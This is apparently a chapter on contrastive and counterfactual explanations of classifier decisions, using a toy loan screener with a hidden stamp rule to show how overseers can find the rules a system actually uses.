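Suppose we know that exactly one of Smith and Jones has paresis, and nothing else that distinguishes them. The probability that it is Smith is then one half. It rises to 1 if we learn that only Smith had syphilis, but stays at one half if we learn that both did. The test therefore gives the right answer in both versions, and it doesn't matter that paresis is rare even among people with syphilis.

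Sober objects that changing a probability is not enough to explain a contrast. In an adapted version of the paresis case, we already know that Jones had syphilis and then learn that Smith had it too. This raises the probability that Smith is the one with paresis, but only to one half, which hardly explains why it was Smith. Sober instead requires that X describe what caused P to be true and Q to be false, and that X make P more probable than Q. If someone draws a green ball from an urn that is 20% green and 80% red, the urn's contents can explain why the ball was green rather than purple, but not why it was green rather than red.

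This disagreement matters for AI systems that choose their outputs partly at random, as many language models do. Suppose a model had an 80% chance of recommending approval and a 20% chance of recommending refusal, and it recommended refusal. By Sober's standard, those probabilities cannot explain why it recommended refusal rather than approval. An overseer could still ask why refusal had a 20% chance rather than almost none, which is probably the more useful question.

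### Are all explanations contrastive?

Non-contrastivists think that explaining a plain fact is more basic than explaining a contrast, and that any contrastive question reduces to plain ones. Temple, John Carroll, David-Hillel Ruben and Michael Strevens have defended versions of this view. A well-known argument against it comes from Lipton's *Inference to the Best Explanation* (2004). Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out. If a contrast can be easier to explain than the plain fact, explaining the contrast can't include explaining the fact.

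Carroll replies that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers finds this hard to believe and gives a more extreme example. If someone keeps sticking a knife into their hand and says that a fire would hurt even more, this might explain why they chose the knife rather than the fire, but not why they are stabbing themselves. Gijsbers thinks Hitchcock's approach offers non-contrastivists a better defence. They can say that explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P while assuming that either P or Q happened, and that this extra assumption makes the contrastive question easier to answer.

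Against contrastivism, Paul Humphreys and Paul Markwick argue that someone could ask why a sample of copper burned green without wondering why it didn't burn red or any other colour. Contrastivists can answer that the foil is the copper not burning green. Ruben calls this kind of rewording a "tedious pleonasm", and Gijsbers agrees that a contrast which excludes nothing isn't really a contrast.

Gijsbers concludes that each side is describing part of the same thing. A full explanation of P would cover every way P could have failed to happen, and a contrastive explanation is a fragment of it. Nobody can give the full explanation of an event in the world. Even a set of conditions that guarantees the event may leave out what we want to know. Suppose you see a colleague fall past your third-floor window, and someone explains that a second ago he was falling past the fifth floor with nothing in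 the way. Together with the laws of motion, this guarantees that he would pass your window, but you wanted to know why he wasn't safely inside. Both sides can accept this picture, so Gijsbers thinks they are only arguing about which kind deserves the name "explanation".

Shan takes this proposal seriously but is not fully satisfied with it. If nobody ever gives a full explanation, the non-contrastive category is empty in practice, and real contrastive questions often involve several contrasts at once. Shan thinks that neither side has completed its case, and that we may need a theory that explains, without relying on contrasts, why explanations are relative to a question. Shan also mentions Petri Ylikoski's weaker position, that we *can* treat anything we want to explain as a contrast and that doing so is fruitful.

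The weaker position is enough for oversight. Even if not every explanation is contrastive, the falling colleague's case shows a risk of relying on sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason guarantees the decision, but it may not answer the overseer's question.

### One file or two

Miller distinguishes counterfactual questions, which ask why one case turned out as P rather than Q, from bi-factual questions, which ask why one case turned out as P while another turned out as Q. He defines answers to both using structural causal models, which represent a system as variables and equations that show how each variable depends on others. The answer to a counterfactual question pairs values that helped to cause P with different values of the same variables that would have helped to cause Q. For a bi-factual question, the paired values come from two actual cases. In both types of answer the paired values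 must differ, which is Miller's version of the Difference Condition.

Gijsbers draws much the same distinction and thinks some of the philosophical dispute comes from ignoring it. "Why did Adam eat the apple rather than throw it away?" concerns a single case with incompatible alternatives. "Why did Smith rather than Jones get paresis?" concerns two cases, and answering it takes two explanations that apply the same generalisation to Smith and to Jones. Carroll's favourite examples compare two cases, which may be why he thinks contrastive questions split into two plain ones.

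The two questions can lead an overseer to different conclusions. Consider three files from the loan screener.

| File | Income | Record | Stamp | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | adequate | clean | yes | approve |
| 2 | adequate | not clean | no | refuse |
| 3 | adequate | not clean | yes | approve |

Any correct answer to the question "Why did the screener approve File 1 rather than refuse it?" mentions the stamp. No single change would have led to a refusal, because the file would have had to lose its stamp and also either its adequate income or its clean record.

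An overseer might ask why the screener approved File 1 and refused File 2, when the files differ in both record and stamp. An overseer who sees the pair will naturally attribute the different decisions to the record, because the bank's rule is based on the record, and may never think about the stamp. The comparison doesn't show that this is wrong, since either a clean record or a stamp would have been enough to get File 2 approved.

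Comparing File 3 with File 2 is much more useful. They match in everything the bank cares about and still got different decisions, so the screener must be using something the bank doesn't care about. The overseer can conclude this without knowing about the stamp. Lipton noticed that comparing two actual cases has this advantage, because it holds fixed whatever they share, even if we don't know everything they share.

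Lipton also thought that we usually make such comparisons because we can't make a better one. When we ask why Smith rather than Jones got paresis, we often want to know what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed healthy. We can't observe that, so we look at Jones instead. An overseer can often make the better comparison, because a program can run the same file again with one value changed. The formal contrastive explanations used in AI rely on comparing a case with altered copies of itself in this way. But somebody has to choose what to change, whereas comparing two real files can reveal a difference that nobody thought to look for.

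The trouble is that the right pair may not exist. The bank's old files, for instance, include none like File 3.

### The argument for giving overseers contrastive explanations

The case for contrastive explanations in oversight goes roughly like this.

1. People who ask why a system gave output P want to know why it gave P rather than some foil Q.
2. A good answer therefore identifies what made the difference between P and Q.
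3. Overseers ask such questions about the systems they check.
4. The overseer knows which foil to name, or the person or program giving the explanation can work it out.
5. Answers to these questions help overseers to notice bad rules.
6. So explanations for overseers should be contrastive.

The premise about what people want to know is plausible even if some explanations are not contrastive. According to Miller, people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, and the foil is what they expected instead. The explainer can therefore also learn from the foil what the questioner doesn't know. Miller adds that contrastive explanations are simpler and less demanding for both parties, because they only have to cover the difference between the fact and the foil.

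Lipton gives a good reason to accept the premise about differences. Suppose a car is belching black smoke, and its owner gets a complete explanation, listing causes that together guarantee the smoke. Many of these, such as the fuel and the running engine, also cause the car to run normally, and removing one of them might just stop the car. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more useful for repairing it. We can hold fixed everything the two situations share and cite only what makes the difference, which Lipton calls "sufficiency on the cheap".

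The premise about knowing the foil is the weak point. The car's owner can name the foil because the smoke is visible. But if the screener approves File 1, which has a good income, a clean record and a stamp, the overseer has no reason to be surprised, because the bank wants such files approved. In Khalifa's account, a demand for explanation is a kind of objection, and a foil is something one could reasonably have expected instead. Copernicus's critics, for example, asked why the stars appeared fixed rather than shifting over the year, because they thought a moving Earth would make them shift. The approval of File 1 conflicts with nothing the overseer believes, so it prompts no such objection.

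The most serious gap in the argument is probably that an overseer who waits to be surprised will not ask why the screener approved File 1 rather than refusing it. The explanation itself isn't at fault, because a correct answer to that question would have to mention the stamp.

People sometimes ask about things they fully expect. Grimm (2008) quotes the philosopher Jonathan Lear, who imagines beings that watch the sun set and the moon rise, come to expect it, and never wonder why. Lear says we are not like that, and Grimm agrees that the tides and other regular phenomena strike us as needing an explanation. An overseer can also ask out of duty. So an overseer may still ask about answers they expected, but they can no longer use surprise to choose which decisions to ask about or what to compare them with.

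Without a definite foil, a "why" question may have no clear target. Lavelle and colleagues consider the question "Why are we staying alive?" We would be dead if there were nerve gas in the room, an earthquake or a meteor strike, but the absence of any one of these is a sensible answer only if the situation makes it the relevant alternative. "Why is the screener still making good decisions?" has the same problem, because the screener could have gone wrong in countless ways and the overseer doesn't know which one to ask about.

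This problem arises for the screener even though it has only two outputs, so that "refuse" is the only foil for "approve". Naming the other output doesn't specify how it would have come about. Lipton points out that an event could fail to happen in many ways, and that a specific foil helps us know which of them to consider and what to hold fixed. An overseer who asks why the screener approved File 1 rather than refusing it *as it would refuse a bad risk* is asking about income and record, with the stamp held fixed. The question is about the stamp if the overseer instead asks why the screener didn't refuse the file *as it would if the file came from another branch*, but only someone who already suspects the stamp is likely to ask that.

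### Can the overseer do without knowing the foil?

One reply is that whoever gives the explanation can infer the foil, as people constantly do in conversation. Hilton (1991) argues that understanding a causal question requires understanding its implicit contrast, and that the same words can mean different things if the contrast changes. But if the overseer expected the approval and has no particular alternative in mind, there is no useful foil to infer. If a program then supplies a normal alternative, such as an applicant who is a bad risk, it will steer the explanation towards the features that ought to matter. Sutton's priest could tell that he had got an answer to the wrong question, but an overseer who is told that an applicant had a clean record would have no clue that the same thing had happened.

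Another reply is to answer for every foil at once, which would be Gijsbers's full explanation. Such an explanation can't be given for events in the world, because their causes go back indefinitely. It is possible in principle for a system with a fixed list of features, because an input can be altered in only a limited number of ways. For File 1, only two smallest changes lead to a refusal, and both include removing the stamp. But a larger system can have too many such changes for anyone to read, and a language model has a practically unlimited number of possible responses to serve as foils. The method also can't expose a rule that played no part in the decision, so a reader learns nothing about the stamp from a sound file that doesn't have one.

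The most promising reply is to contrast how the system reached its decision with how it was supposed to reach it, much like asking why a car is smoking rather than running normally. Overseers usually know something about the intended rule, even if they don't know the actual one, so they can draw the foil from it without having to be surprised by the decision.

However, this reply is circular when put as a "why" question, because an overseer who asks why the screener went by the stamp rather than by income and record has already found the fault. Gijsbers makes the related point about the falling colleague that if we knew which factor to ask about, we would normally ask a factual question, such as whether he was suicidal. The overseer's version would be "Does the stamp matter?", which nobody has thought to ask.

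The overseer can avoid the circle by using the intended rule to choose what to change. Lavelle and colleagues describe a check on causal explanations that they call the test of difference closure. If we think a factor made the difference between two outcomes, we make the case match the foil in that respect and see whether the foil's outcome follows. For instance, if a plant dies even when Daisy waters it, her failure to water it was not the explanation. To test whether the screener approved File 1 because of the good income and the clean record, the overseer gives the applicant a bad record, changes nothing else, and runs the file again. The bank's rule now requires a refusal, but the screener still approves, so the overseer knows that something other than income and record is deciding the case.

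An overseer can do this without suspecting the stamp or being surprised by the original decision, but needs an intended rule clear enough to determine which changes should reverse the decision. Such a rule is easy to state for a toy loan screener and much harder for a system that marks essays or gives advice. The method also works only on files that carry the stamp. It can still save a lot of effort. If 2% of sound files are stamped, altering about 150 sound files chosen at random gives a 95% chance of exposing the rule, whereas checking outputs alone took roughly 3,000 files in the earlier example of one wrong approval per thousand.

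## Counterfactual and contrastive explanations of a classifier's decision

An overseer can give an applicant a bad record and run the file again, but has to choose which feature to change. A program can instead search for the smallest change that reverses the decision. A list of only the features it changed is a contrastive explanation, and the altered file with the new values is a counterfactual explanation. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, but the explanations don't always give the overseer the same information.

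### Which features to change, and to what

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, give a formal definition of a contrastive explanation. Write f for the decision rule and x for the instance, as before. A set of features z is a contrastive explanation of f(x) if

- f(x*) ≠ f(x) for at least one instance x* that matches x on every feature outside z, and
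- no smaller set inside z also has this property.

A sufficient reason has to hold for every instance with the listed values, whereas a contrastive explanation needs only one altered instance that gets a different decision. A counterfactual explanation is that altered instance. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have approved it if they had earned £45,000. The contrastive explanation is {income}, which gives neither the amount nor the direction of the change. With yes-or-no features, the contrastive and counterfactual explanations give the same information, because each feature has only one other value.

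The screener approves the loan file with an adequate income (A), a record that is not clean (B is false) and a branch stamp (S). Because the stamp guarantees approval, changing the income, the record or both would not alter the decision, but removing the stamp would lead to a refusal. {S} is therefore the only contrastive explanation, and the overseer learns from it that this approval depended on the stamp.

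File 1 has all three features, and changing only one of them does not reverse the decision. An overseer who tested the features one at a time might therefore conclude that none of them mattered. The contrastive explanations are the two smallest changes that do reverse it, {A, S} and {B, S}, as described earlier.

A program can find a contrastive explanation by first letting all the features change. It then tries fixing each feature in turn at its original value, and keeps it fixed only if a different decision is still possible. For this file, the explanation includes the stamp whatever order the program uses, but two of the six deletion orders for a sufficient reason removed the stamp.

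{A, S} is easy to misread, though. Someone told that the screener would have refused the file if the income had been inadequate and the stamp missing may think that approval requires both an adequate income and the stamp. But because the set is minimal, an inadequate income alone would not have changed the decision. The bank should worry that the stamp can make up for an inadequate income.

### Searching for the nearest altered input

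Trying every combination of values is impossible for most systems. Wachter and colleagues turn the search into a numerical problem that ordinary training software can solve. The program looks for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the altered input, and y′ is the target score. The squared difference between them is zero when the altered input gets exactly the target score. The distance d(x, x′) measures how far the altered input is from the original, so minimising it keeps the change small.

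The number λ sets how much missing the target score matters relative to the size of the change to the input. If λ is too low, the best solution may leave the input almost unchanged and miss the target. The program therefore solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target. Unlike training, which adjusts a neural network's weights to fit the data, this search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. It can get stuck at an input that is better than its immediate neighbours but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result.

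They suggest the distance

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance of its values from their own median. Dividing by it makes a given change cheaper in a feature that varies widely. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squared ones, tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

### The choice of distance

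Wachter and colleagues use a small neural network to show how much the distance matters. The network predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They ask what would give each student an average predicted grade. These are the answers for one black student whose predicted grade was below average.

| Distance measure | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
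| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original values | 3.3 | 28.0 | black (1) |
| Squared differences, unscaled | 3.5 | 28.1 | −0.3 |
| The same, with race limited to 0 or 1 | 5.3 | 28.9 | white (0) |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation, race limited | 3.4 | 33.4 | white (0) |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD, race limited | 3.3 | 33.5 | white (0) |

Without scaling, a change of a whole grade point counts for no more than a change of a single exam mark, so the program mostly changes the grades. For another student, it returns a grade average of −1.6. Scaling fixes this, and with the last measure the program does not change the grades.

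This student's explanations show the network's bias under all of these measures, but the final explanations for white students, from the same network, mention only the exam score. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

Scaling can also hide a rare feature. Suppose the screener refuses a file that has an adequate income but no clean record and no stamp. Either a clean record or a stamp would get it approved, so {B} and {S} are both contrastive explanations. The median absolute deviation can't help choose between them, because for a yes-or-no feature it is zero unless the two values are equally common. If the program divides by the standard deviation instead, and 2% of files have a stamp and 30% lack a clean record, then adding the stamp is a distance of about 7.1 and cleaning the record is a distance of about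 2.2. The program reports the record because its distance is smaller, and the overseer isn't told about the stamp.

Even with a fixed distance measure, many inputs may be equally near. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) tried to list all the nearest ones for 3,755 decisions by models made of many decision trees. They measured distance by the number of changed features and counted inputs between the same cut-offs as one. In the 3,327 cases that finished within five minutes, the median number of nearest inputs was 19 and the maximum was 17,697. If a program shows only one of them, the overseer can't see that it was selected from several equally near inputs.

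### Must the altered input be plausible?

The nearest input that would change a classifier's decision can be unrealistic. Wachter and colleagues note that their method is closely related to adversarial perturbation, in which an attacker makes tiny changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it, and they call such a perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". The altered images seem to lie slightly outside the range of real ones, so they think counterfactuals can't yet reliably explain decisions about images.

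*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveys 100 methods and reports that, for some, up to 36% of the altered inputs fall outside the data distribution. In one example, the method of Wachter and colleagues altered a recording of brain activity by a distance of only 3.88 but added an unnatural spike. The nearest real recording with a different classification was 38.29 away. Keane and colleagues doubt that users would find either recording plausible.

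Developers can use constraints to rule out some nonsensical counterfactuals. *ReasonX* (2026) lets the user require an age between 0 and 120. Other methods allow only inputs that resemble the training data. This carries the same risk as treating a correlation in the bank's old files as a constraint on sufficient reasons. A program that allowed only inputs resembling those files would not add a stamp to the unstamped file above, and would report only the record.

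### Assumptions behind the advice

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue that these explanations help applicants only under conditions that people easily overlook. A change in a feature has to correspond to something the applicant can do. The scales of different features have to be comparable, and following the advice must not conflict with the rest of the applicant's life. The model also has to stay the same over time, have only two outcomes, and keep responding in the same direction as a feature increases.

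The main example is a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant who is told to earn more might take a better-paid job, but this resets their length of employment and could lead to another refusal. An applicant who stays and waits for a raise increases both, so a smaller raise than the explanation suggests might be enough. The advice assumes that income can change while everything else stays the same.

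Causal methods address this by modeling how features affect one another, so that changing one feature also changes those that depend on it. Wachter and colleagues defend treating features as independent. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain, and that applicants can also use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their data, where one field can be wrong even if the others are right.

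An overseer has a better reason to prefer changing features independently. If a new job changes both income and length of employment, and the decision flips, it isn't clear which of them the system used. Changing each separately would show which, even if no real applicant could change only one. But causal methods may be needed when a forbidden feature acts through other features. If a lender's model has no field for race but uses the default rate at the applicant's school, the overseer can't change race directly and would need an account of how race relates to schools to find the connection.

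Counterfactual explanations can also mislead people about causes in the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people what a friend should do to earn more. Some read that an AI system would have predicted a higher salary if the friend had, for example, owned an office plant. This group recommended such actions more strongly than people who saw only the system's prediction, though they didn't consider the features better predictors of salary. In a second experiment, a reminder that AI systems capture correlations reduced the effect. An overseer who learns that the stamp affects the screener could similarly make the mistake of thinking it has something to do with repayment.

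Barocas and colleagues also object to scaling features by their spread in the data. One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in a job, and another's might make it $10,000, so the two lenders would give different advice. Applicants care about how hard a change is for them. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 people chose between pairs of changes that would get a loan approved. They preferred the change that was nearer by the standard measure only about 64% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked pairs on which that measure disagreed with one weighted by difficulty.

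Making the advice easier to follow may make the explanation worse for oversight. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations that favour easily changed features could conceal a decision that hinged on race. Similarly, if the program treated the stamp as something an applicant can't change, it would find no way to get the stamped file with a bad record refused. An overseer should let the program alter every feature, including those nobody could change in real life.

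Another response to Barocas and colleagues is to offer several different counterfactuals and let the applicant choose. *ReasonX* selects them based on how close the altered inputs are to the original and how far apart they are from each other. For the refused file, a program that gave two counterfactuals could report both the record and the stamp. Barocas and colleagues note that lenders may resist, because enough examples would let outsiders reconstruct the model. This is much less of a problem when the explanations go to an overseer who works for the lender.

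### Any other decision, or a particular one

When a system has more than two outputs, the program needs instructions on which of them to aim for. The 2020 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues distinguishes a basic contrastive explanation, where any other output will do, from a targeted one, where the new output must be a particular class. The theorem linking contrastive explanations to sufficient reasons covers only the basic kind.

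The choice of target outcome can change the explanation. Barocas and colleagues describe a borrower who wants a loan only at a low interest rate. An explanation of how to get a high-interest loan doesn't show her how to get the one she wants, and she may not realise that it concerns a high-interest loan. If the screener could also refer files to a loan officer, the smallest change that alters the decision on an approved file might lead to a referral rather than a refusal. An overseer worried about wrongful approvals should therefore name refusal as the target.

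### One altered file and no second history

Even a targeted contrastive explanation answers a narrower question than the philosophers asked. Lipton's Difference Condition requires a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil, but an altered copy of a loan file has no history. The program can establish that the screener would have refused the file without its stamp, but not how the stamp got there or why the screener learned to use it. Wachter and colleagues accept this limit and say their explanations describe how a decision depends on outside facts but do not describe the system's internal logic.

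Varying one file also can't answer what Miller calls bi-factual questions, which compare two real cases. *Why this and not that?* (2025) comes closer to answering them with a logical framework that takes both sides of the contrast as input and separates their differences from what they have in common.

### Short explanations and what they leave out

Miller argues that contrastive explanations are simpler because they only have to cover a difference, and this argument still applies to overseers. If a minimal change includes a forbidden feature, that feature will be one of very few listed.

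Contrastive explanations were much shorter than sufficient reasons in the 2026 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues. For tree-based models, contrastive explanations contained 2.0 features on average and sufficient reasons 9.0. For small neural networks, the averages were 2.1 and 19.7. Other search methods may change far more features. On the tree-based models, the method of Wachter and colleagues changed 20.6 on average, though it is designed to minimise the total size of the changes, not their number.

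However, a decision can have many of these short explanations, just as it can have many sufficient reasons, so an overseer can't always rely on seeing just one. On a German credit dataset, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) found an average of about 67 contrastive explanations per decision, compared with 59 sufficient reasons.

Contrastive explanations are also short partly because they leave out the conditions under which the change works. The 2026 paper proposes a fuller explanation that lists both the features to change and those that must keep their values to guarantee the new decision. For the tree-based models, it listed about 8 fixed features in addition to the 2 changed ones, slightly more in total than a sufficient reason. So an overseer can get a short answer about what the decision depended on in one case, but usually not about when the same change would work again.

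When the nearest change is an artefact, that artefact is sometimes what the overseer needs to find. In the 2020 paper, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated fakes. For an image of a real 6, they mapped every pixel that could reverse the decision by itself. Many of these pixels were at the edge of the image, far from the digit. The fakes sometimes had a few grey pixels there, which real images seldom did, and the classifier had come to rely on this defect. Seen alone, one such pixel would have looked like a meaningless adversarial change. The researchers could recognise the shortcut because they mapped many explanations together and knew about the defect in the fakes.

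A change can also flip the output while revealing almost nothing about the rule. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the system might classify a random sample of other inputs, beyond what the decision itself tells us. They prove that counterfactual explanations are not informative if the system could be any differentiable function, because such a function can do almost anything away from the original input and its counterfactual. The explanations become informative if we know that the system's score can't change too fast between nearby inputs. They prove a similar result for anchors and decision trees, so the weakness isn't specific to counterfactuals.

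People tend to read more into a counterfactual than it guarantees. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine an applicant with $4,000 in the bank who is told that $14,000 would have secured a loan. She will probably assume that $15,000 would work too, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. If the model is complex, both assumptions may be false. Günther and colleagues propose adding a card that states where the explanation holds. In their example from a credit dataset, an applicant is advised to save 100 marks, and the card states that this works only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account. An overseer might well want to know why a checking account should matter, but wouldn't have known to ask from the counterfactual alone.

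The running example in the 2026 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues is the loan screener's rule with unnamed features. The refused file has two fuller explanations. One is that a clean record leads to approval as long as the income stays adequate, with or without a stamp. The other is that a stamp leads to approval whatever the income and record. The explanation about the stamp gives the overseer the whole bad rule. The one about the record is equally correct and well guaranteed, but an overseer who sees only that one will think the screener is working as intended.

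## How the two forms determine each other

The refused file, which has an adequate income but no clean record and no stamp, has two contrastive explanations, {B} and {S}. An overseer who sees only {B} won't learn about the stamp, but the file's only sufficient reason, {B, S}, includes it. For File 1, which has all three features, an overseer who sees only the sufficient reason {A, B} won't learn about the stamp, while both contrastive explanations, {A, S} and {B, S}, include it.

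This pattern follows from a theorem in the 2020 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues. Anyone who has all the sufficient reasons for a decision can work out all its contrastive explanations, and vice versa, without running the system again.

### The theorem and its proof

A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. It is minimal if removing any element would make it miss one of the sets. The theorem states that, for any given decision,

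- the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and
- the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons.

To prove the first part, take any set X of features, fix them at the file's values, and let all the other features vary.

1. Suppose X misses some contrastive explanation, meaning that they have no feature in common. Then every feature in that explanation is free to vary. Changing those features can flip the decision while X stays fixed, so X does not guarantee the decision.
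2. Suppose instead that X hits every contrastive explanation but still doesn't guarantee the decision. Then some altered file has the same values for X and gets a different decision. The features on which it differs from the original all lie outside X. Since changing them flips the decision, they contain a contrastive explanation, and X misses it. This contradicts the assumption, so X does guarantee the decision.

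The sets that guarantee the decision are therefore exactly the hitting sets. A sufficient reason is a guaranteeing set that contains no smaller guaranteeing set, so it is a minimal hitting set.

The second part is similar. Let Y be the set of features that may change. If Y contains no feature from some sufficient reason, that reason stays in place and the decision can't flip. If Y contains at least one feature from every sufficient reason, the features outside Y don't include a whole one, so they don't guarantee the decision and some change to Y flips it. The contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that can flip the decision, so they are the minimal sets that contain at least one feature from every sufficient reason.

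We can check the first part on File 1 by going through every set of features that could be fixed.

| Features fixed | Contrastive explanations missed | Guarantees approval? | Sufficient reason? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | {A, S} and {B, S} | no | no |
| {A} | {B, S} | no | no |
| {B} | {A, S} | no | no |
| {S} | none | yes | **yes** |
| {A, B} | none | yes | **yes** |
| {A, S} | none | yes | no, because {S} is enough |
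| {B, S} | none | yes | no, because {S} is enough |
| {A, B, S} | none | yes | no, because {S} is enough |

Marques-Silva (2022) notes in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that fixing more features never breaks a guarantee, and letting more features change never removes a way to flip the decision. This makes both forms easier to compute, because a program can check that a set is minimal by removing one feature at a time, without trying every smaller set.

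### From faulty parts to feature values

The theorem builds on Raymond Reiter's "A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles" (1987), which is about finding faults in systems made of components. If a torch doesn't light, its battery, switch and bulb can't all be working. Reiter calls such a set of components a conflict. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would account for what we observe. The torch has three possible diagnoses, each consisting of one component. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts.

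Marques-Silva's survey shows how to translate an explanation problem into a diagnosis problem. Components become features, and a working component becomes a feature that keeps its value. The observation to explain is that the system did *not* make the decision it made. A minimal conflict is then a sufficient reason, and a diagnosis is a contrastive explanation. Marques-Silva admits that this translation can seem "somewhat artificial".

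Ignatiev and colleagues reach the theorem through research on contradictory statements. For File 1, the statements are that the income is adequate, the record is clean and the file has a stamp. Together, they contradict a refusal by the screener. A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a group of these statements that contradicts a refusal and contains no unnecessary statement, so each one is a sufficient reason. A minimal correction subset is a group that we could withdraw to remove the contradiction, again with no unnecessary statement, so each one is a contrastive explanation. Computer scientists had already developed fast algorithms for finding both kinds of subset, and the theorem lets them use those algorithms to find explanations.

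### The same features, with different prominence

It follows that a feature occurs in some sufficient reason if and only if it occurs in some contrastive explanation. Suppose the stamp is in a sufficient reason. Without the stamp, that set would no longer share a feature with every contrastive explanation, so at least one contrastive explanation shares only the stamp with the sufficient reason. The same argument works in the other direction.

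An overseer who could read every explanation of a decision would therefore find the same features in either form. If the stamp is missing from all the sufficient reasons, as it is for an unstamped file with a good income and a clean record, contrastive explanations won't reveal it either, and the overseer needs to look at a different file. The choice of form matters because overseers see only one or a few explanations of each decision.

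The two forms can also lead an overseer to rank features differently. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) measures a feature's importance by the share of a decision's explanations that include it. For File 1, the stamp, the income and the record are equally important among the sufficient reasons, because each is in one of the two. Among the contrastive explanations, the stamp is the most important, because it is in both, while the income and the record are each in only one.

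In two cases, any single explanation includes the feature the overseer needs to see. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that a feature that can flip the decision by itself is in every sufficient reason. By the same logic, a feature that guarantees the decision by itself is in every contrastive explanation. For example, if a stamp guarantees approval, every contrastive explanation for approving a stamped file includes the stamp, and every sufficient reason for a refusal includes the stamp's absence.

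An overseer who doesn't yet know about the stamp can't tell which case applies, so it makes sense to ask for one explanation of each form, although both may leave out the stamp. Suppose the screener approved any file with an adequate income and either a clean record or a stamp. For File 1, the sufficient reasons would be {A, B} and {A, S}, and the contrastive explanations would be {A} and {B, S}. An overseer who saw only {A, B} and {A} would have one explanation of each form and still not know about the stamp.

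### Where the theorem stops

The theorem applies only to exact explanations. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, reports that Anchors and similar methods usually return sets of features that are not sufficient for the prediction. Such errors carry over from one form to the other. If a program wrongly listed {A} and {S} as the sufficient reasons for File 1, their only minimal hitting set would be {A, S}, and the clean record would be missing from both forms.

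The proof still works if we exclude some possible inputs, but only if we exclude them for both forms. If we allow only files like the bank's old ones, the refused file has {B} as its only contrastive explanation, as noted earlier. Its sufficient reason also shrinks, from {B, S} to {B}, because no allowed file has a stamp without a clean record. The theorem still holds, but the stamp no longer appears in either form. An overseer who compared the shortened contrastive list with a sufficient reason that covered all inputs would notice the mismatch.

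The theorem covers contrastive explanations only when any other decision counts as a change. If the screener can also refer files to a loan officer, a set of features could rule out every refusal and still allow a referral, so it wouldn't guarantee approval. The proof still works if we replace "guarantees approval" with "guarantees that the screener does not refuse". An overseer who worries about wrongful approvals could therefore ask what guarantees that a file is not refused, and the answers would match the contrastive explanations whose target is refusal.

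The theorem concerns sets of features, so it doesn't determine the new values in a counterfactual explanation, such as the income of £45,000 that would have got the earlier applicant a loan. Izza and colleagues show that widening the values in an explanation to ranges doesn't change the sets of features, so the theorem still applies when an explanation uses ranges.

In a 2026 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues prove a separate result that does involve the new values. If changing a minimal set of features flips a decision, then the new values of those features are part of a sufficient reason for the new decision. For example, File 1 would be refused if it had an inadequate income and no stamp, and those two values are a sufficient reason for that refusal. This reason is harder to misread than the contrastive explanation {A, S}, because it means that every file with neither an adequate income nor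 a stamp is refused.

### Listing every explanation

Finding a contrastive explanation usually takes less work than finding a sufficient reason. According to Ignatiev and colleagues, a program can find a contrastive explanation with a number of solver calls that grows only logarithmically with the number of features. Known methods for finding a sufficient reason, such as deleting features one at a time, need at least a linear number of calls in the worst case. A standard image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and the base-2 logarithm of 784 is about 10, so the difference can be large. It is smaller in practice if a program uses deletion for both forms. In the 2026 experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues on models made of many decision trees, finding a sufficient reason took 1.5 seconds on average and finding a contrastive explanation took 0.8 seconds.

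The difference is greater for a complete list. A program can list contrastive explanations directly by finding one, blocking it and searching for another until none are left. Ignatiev and colleagues knew of no direct way to list sufficient reasons, but the theorem provides an indirect one. The program proposes a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations found so far, and a solver checks whether fixing those features guarantees the decision. If so, the set is a sufficient reason. If not, the solver returns an altered file with a different decision, and the program extracts a new contrastive explanation from it. The search could go like this for File 1.

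| Proposed set | Guarantees approval? | Explanation found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | no | contrastive explanation {A, S} |
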